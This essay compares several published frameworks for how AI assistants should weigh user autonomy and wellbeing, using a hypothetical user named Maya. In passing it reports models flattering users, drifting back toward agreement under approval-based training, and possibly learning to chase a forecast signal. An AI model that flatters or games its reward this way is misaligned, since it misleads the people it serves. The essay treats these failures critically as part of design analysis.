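Models can still break these rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own do not yet fully reflect the Spec. On the day of the October revision, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce flattering language. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the change applied to Free, Go and signed-out users, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. The subscribers' model may already have flattered people less, but all the models were supposed to follow the same Spec.

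### Why OpenAI's models shouldn't pursue the good of humanity

OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and doesn't want its models to pursue it independently. It argues that people disagree about what benefits society. A model that obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society would be applying a view OpenAI had trained into it, so OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone who used the model. OpenAI therefore wants the model to follow the chain of command even when some people dislike the result. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business.

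Under this argument, OpenAI has less moral influence, but it still has some because people there choose the hard rules and the defaults. The company accepts that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make, and gives this as a reason to publish the rules so that people can dispute them.

The October text applies similar reasoning to what is good for one person. A model that follows instructions too zealously and one that is too eager to please both fail people in unforeseen cases, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The passage, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), tells the model to consider how a person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. The model can raise these points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the person would decide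 as their actual decision. Enoch made nearly the same distinction between hypothetical and actual consent.

The Spec's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. By the same reasoning, the assistant should probably treat Maya's late-night resignation letter as a soft paternalist would, by checking with her once before sending it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The email seems to be one of the obvious ones, since few people would object to a single warning. A harder case would be Maya calmly deciding, for the fifth week in a row, to put off seeing her friends until the next week. The quoted passage allows the assistant to point out the pattern but doesn't specify how many times.

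### What an open request permits

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The chain of command also applies to underspecified requests. An agent may fill in missing details, but it should control side effects. It should prefer reversible actions, keep them proportionate to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises, while still finishing the work reasonably quickly.

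This fits the earlier judgement that the assistant may draft Maya's email to her manager but should ask before declining a meeting. In October OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, a change Mowshowitz regrets. Maya could now presumably loosen the rule by writing, "Move whatever you like this week and don't check with me." She doesn't mention side effects in her first message, so the default would still apply. Even if she loosened the rule, her colleagues' interests would still matter, because the value of care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

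Mowshowitz notes a new rule against using delegation or indirect action to get around a prohibition. Under this rule, if a user tells the assistant never to email her manager, it also must not get another program to send the message.

The revision also covers what a model may do with things it remembers. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who tells ChatGPT in one conversation that they are pregnant, and in another asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of that message. Similarly, an assistant that rebooks Maya's dinner shouldn't tell her friends that she has been up watching videos, even if that would explain why she wants an earlier table.

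### Claude's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to look for what the person wants from this exchange, the deeper goal behind their request, and the unstated standards they would expect a reply to meet.

For Maya, the first is probably help tonight with feeling stuck. The second could be the promotion, her evenings or something she hasn't mentioned. The third might include not contacting her manager and not suggesting a routine that takes six hours a week. An assistant needs to ask only about the second, since it can guess the other two with reasonable confidence.

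The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Claude can voice a concern and then do as the person asks. Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it.

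Maya would probably endorse relying on Claude to fit in a dentist's appointment. It is harder to judge whether she would endorse having Claude plan her weeks for a year. Claude would have to predict what she would think on reflection, and her lack of practice may make even her considered answer less reliable, as it does her monthly renewals. The test works better if Claude asks her early, while she can still compare planning her own weeks with having them planned.

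### Advice on important decisions

A reply can satisfy all of these rules and still be poor advice. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which proposes wording that developers could add to their documents. Its author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative. The author invented four people who need advice, wrote the reply each ought to get, and compared it with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote. Because the same person invented the cases and judged the answers, the comparison illustrates a view of good advice more than it measures the models.

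In three of the cases, the decision affects many people. The head of an AI company wonders whether to pause development, an executive is dividing computing power between teams, and a senator's aide is choosing which health bills to support. The author found that the assistants tended to analyse the question in detail, even when they knew too little, and seldom questioned how the person was going about the decision. The draft text therefore tells an assistant to do more of the following when the stakes are high:

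- point out options beyond the two the person has named;
- mention biases that anyone in the same position might have;
- ask whether the person should decide this alone, quickly, or with the information they have.

If Maya asked whether to resign or wait for the promotion, this assistant would probably mention a transfer or a conversation with her manager, and ask whether she has to decide this month. If she then wanted a recommendation and had told it enough, it would give one.

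The fourth case is close to Maya's. A product manager at a bank feels an "itch" to do something else and asks for options. Ideally, the assistant offers several, then asks whether the itch comes from the daily work, money, a wish for more meaning, or a general sense that it is time for a change. When the manager mentions monotony and meaning, the assistant warns that company founders get bored too, and asks what meaningful work would look like. Maya's assistant could likewise ask whether she feels stuck because of the work itself, the evenings she loses to it, or the wait for promotion.

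Forethought also wants assistants to raise considerations that benefit society, as long as they do so openly. When the senator's aide asks for bills that can pass and will be popular at home, the ideal reply suggests some, then says it will "flag separately" that a less popular bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously. The reply in the career case was also meant to mention social impact, but it lists it among the possible motives without comment. This follows the draft's rule, which requires a separate flag only when a point doesn't address the question. But someone unsure what they want might choose "meaningful or impactful" because the assistant suggested it.

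The draft's rule of thumb is that an assistant should reframe a question if the user would thank it for doing so, now or in hindsight. This is a sensible check on nagging, but it is less reliable when the advice changes what the user cares about.

### Choosing a concierge, a collaborator or a coach

If Maya can choose how much challenge she wants, nobody has to guess. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that AI providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose among three roles. The examples of what each role would do are inferences from the paper's short descriptions.

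| Role | What the user is asking for | If Maya writes "Plan my week" |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Do it | Fills in the calendar |
| Collaborator | Think with me | Works through two possible weeks with her |
| Coach | Challenge me | Asks why Friday's dinner has moved again, then plans the week |

The roles resemble the four models of the doctor's role, but the user picks one openly and can switch at any time. A coach that disagrees would also have to explain why briefly, based on the evidence or the user's stated goals. It could remind Maya that she said she wanted to keep her friends, but it couldn't simply declare that friendship matters more than work.

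Anderson and colleagues argue that the right role for an assistant can change during a conversation, and that current assistants often fail to notice. They want an assistant in this mode to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or dependence on it for ordinary decisions. It could then slow down, describe the pattern and ask whether the person wants it to take a different role. Under this proposal, Maya's assistant might have pointed out her dependence on it after a couple of months of planning her weeks, instead of leaving her to notice a year later.

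A developer could easily create these roles by giving an existing model an instruction such as "act as a coach". Anderson and colleagues reply that training for immediate approval would keep making the model revert to agreeing with people. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, since their model learned when to ask a question from training but not from an instruction. But that experiment was about asking for missing details, and nobody has shown that the same holds for getting a model to challenge people.

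### Terms that users write

*Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a model's possible behaviour as a landscape. Safety training pushes the model away from bad regions, such as manipulation and flattery. That leaves a wide middle area that is safe but may not do anyone much good. It includes the reply that told Maya her resignation was up to her and that she might talk to someone she trusts. The paper proposes also training models towards good regions.

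The paper also proposes, as a hypothesis for research, that this would reduce faults such as flattery before they appear, much as methods from positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms. It doesn't present a finished method.

The obvious danger is that a developer's idea of flourishing becomes everyone's. *Positive Alignment* answers by distinguishing guidance that people consent to from goals that others define or enforce on their behalf. In the first case, users authorise a system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals. Someone who wants an assistant that just follows instructions could have that instead. Maya might write:

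> I want to stay close to my oldest friends and find out by spring whether I can get promoted. Tell me if I cancel on them twice in a row. Don't bring up my sleep. Ask before you contact anyone, and in March, check whether I still want all this.

Under these terms, Maya would have authorised a remark about the second cancelled dinner but not one about her bedtime, however sound. She has no clear goals to write down yet, and if the assistant drafts the terms for her, it may write in its own goals for her. She could start with terms about how it should behave, such as when to ask and what to leave alone, because she can settle those before her goals.

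### Where the five would differ

None of the five texts contains the replies below. They are inferences from what each one recommends.

| Text | "Make my life better" | "Plan my weeks from now on" |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Uses what it knows of her, then asks or suggests a step she can undo | Plans them, and mentions consequences she may have overlooked |
| Claude's constitution | Looks for the goal behind the message | Plans them if she would endorse relying on it, and voices any concern |
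| Forethought | Offers some options and asks what is behind the feeling | Points out how much she is handing over, then helps |
| Anderson and colleagues | Lets her choose a role | Plans them as a concierge, or questions the idea first as a coach |
| *Positive Alignment* | Helps her set out what she wants from it | Plans them within the terms she has set |

All five leave the final decision to Maya. They disagree more about what the assistant should bring up unasked. Suppose the promotion would put her in charge of selling high-interest loans to people who can't afford them, and she wants help preparing for the interview. OpenAI's tobacco example suggests the assistant should help without asking her to defend the job. An assistant following Forethought's draft might say once, openly and separately, that the loans could hurt people, and then help. A coach would have a clear reason to mention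 the harm if Maya had said she wanted work she could be proud of. Without such a goal, the reason to speak up would come from another part of Anderson and colleagues' proposal, which adds constraints for harm to others.

The texts could also differ on how to treat a change of mind. If Maya has asked for a warning after two cancellations, but tonight writes, "Cancel Friday, and don't start," *Positive Alignment* gives some weight to the goal she set earlier. An assistant that follows her latest explicit instruction would cancel without warning her. The assistant should cancel either way, so the disagreement is only over whether to give the warning she had asked for.

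### One set of defaults for many ways of living

An assistant that tells a user "It's your decision" assumes that decisions about a life belong to one person, though the phrase may sound neutral. Suppose Maya's parents depend on her income and her family makes large decisions together. An assistant trained to protect her independence might treat her family's wishes as pressure to resist, even though she regards them as part of what she wants.

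*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence about how far people agree on how an AI model should behave. It analyses short written answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Respondents flatly disagreed about how human-like a model should be and whether it should have guardrails.

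The answers averaged only 40 words, so someone who left out independence may still care about it a great deal. The respondents were also describing a good assistant, not a good life. The main findings show that individuals disagree, which doesn't establish a divide between Western countries and the rest. That disagreement does make it less likely that one set of defaults will suit everyone.

Developers can reply that defaults are only starting points. Many respondents distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which is roughly how the Model Spec works. But people have to notice a default before they can change it, and they can easily miss that someone chose "it's your decision" as the default. *Positive Alignment* goes further, proposing that communities as well as individuals shape these systems. That helps unless they disagree, in which case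 somebody has to decide whose terms the assistant follows. If Maya wants the promotion and her family doesn't, letting Maya decide already favors the individualist view.

That answer still seems right for an assistant that reads her email and acts in her name. The assistant needn't assume that she decides alone. It can ask, "Is there anyone you'd want to involve in this?", which lets her include her parents without giving them control.

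### People who would never choose the coach

An opt-in mode helps only people who choose to be challenged, and they probably already suspect that they need it. Maya, by contrast, was sure that her friends were to blame. People also tend to prefer replies that take their side, and many misjudge how they use AI, so they may not know which mode they need.

Anderson and colleagues don't discuss this objection. They do address a related one, that a wellbeing mode would annoy people who just want a task done, by keeping the mode optional. That makes the first objection stronger. A developer could turn the mode on by default and let people opt out, but that would be a nudge, and it would challenge many people who had asked only for a recipe or a spreadsheet.

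A better compromise would be for the ordinary assistant to offer the coach when it becomes relevant. After Maya's third message about her friends, it could write:

> I've mostly been agreeing with you about this. Would it help if I argued the other side for a few minutes?

She can refuse the offer in one word. But to make it, the ordinary assistant would have to look for patterns in her conversations, which Anderson and colleagues propose only for people who have chosen the wellbeing mode. People should also be able to learn that they cancelled the dinners themselves without selecting a coach, so the offer can't replace honesty in the default mode.

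### Training on results that arrive weeks later

Raters judge a reply within minutes, but it may not be clear until spring whether the advice helped Maya, and by then it is hard to tell which of forty replies made the difference. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable to say once, but repeating it for weeks can put off an honest look at the situation, and rating any single reply would not show that harm.

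They suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side.
2. Train a second model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and reward replies that improve the forecast.
3. Follow people up later, and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

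The second can use a technique called potential-based shaping. If $\Phi(s)$ is the forecast at point $s$ in the conversation and $r$ is the ordinary reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, the model is trained on

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Take $\gamma = 1$, and let the only ordinary reward be Maya's own rating, a month later, of how much the conversation helped. The numbers are invented.

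| Event | Forecast afterwards (0–10) | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | 4 | – |
| The assistant agrees that her friends are to blame | 3 | −1 |
| It asks about the cancelled dinners | 6 | +3 |
| A month later, Maya rates the conversation 7 | none needed | +1 |

The rewards add up to 3, which is her rating minus the first forecast. If the second model had wrongly predicted 9 after the question, that reply would have earned 6 and the last step would have lost 2, so the total would still be 3. Because errors in the forecasts cancel out, the assistant gets useful feedback at each step without having a new goal. But they cancel only if Maya's rating eventually arrives. A developer that skipped the follow-up and rewarded only good forecasts would be training the assistant to get high forecasts. Shaping also can't establish whether Maya's rating was the right thing to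 measure, as Anderson and colleagues point out.

To compare two versions of an assistant by following up with users, a developer would need about 6,300 people for each version. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effect personalisation had in the British advice trial. A company with millions of users could recruit that many even if few agreed to take part, though those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. It could compare versions this way long before it could reliably train on individual replies.

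Following up with people also means collecting sensitive information about their lives. Anderson and colleagues accept this and want the follow-ups to be voluntary, minimal and private. They add that developers already train on substitutes such as engagement, and that this can affect people's lives for years without anyone checking.

### What a developer earns when Maya comes back

If a wellbeing mode worked, Maya might need her assistant less. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and customer retention targets reward continued conversation even when less would be better. A flat subscription weakens this incentive because each extra message adds computing costs but no revenue. But the developer still loses money if Maya feels less stuck and cancels.

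In its Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to but doesn't let them check whether the company meets it, because "non-beneficial" time is hard to identify without knowing what happened to people afterwards.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update. Those tests would reveal a coach that had gradually become more agreeable. Developers could also publish follow-up results alongside usage figures for the mode. If users of the coach reported less regret and came back less often, outsiders could see whether the next update kept the coach as it was or made it harder to leave.
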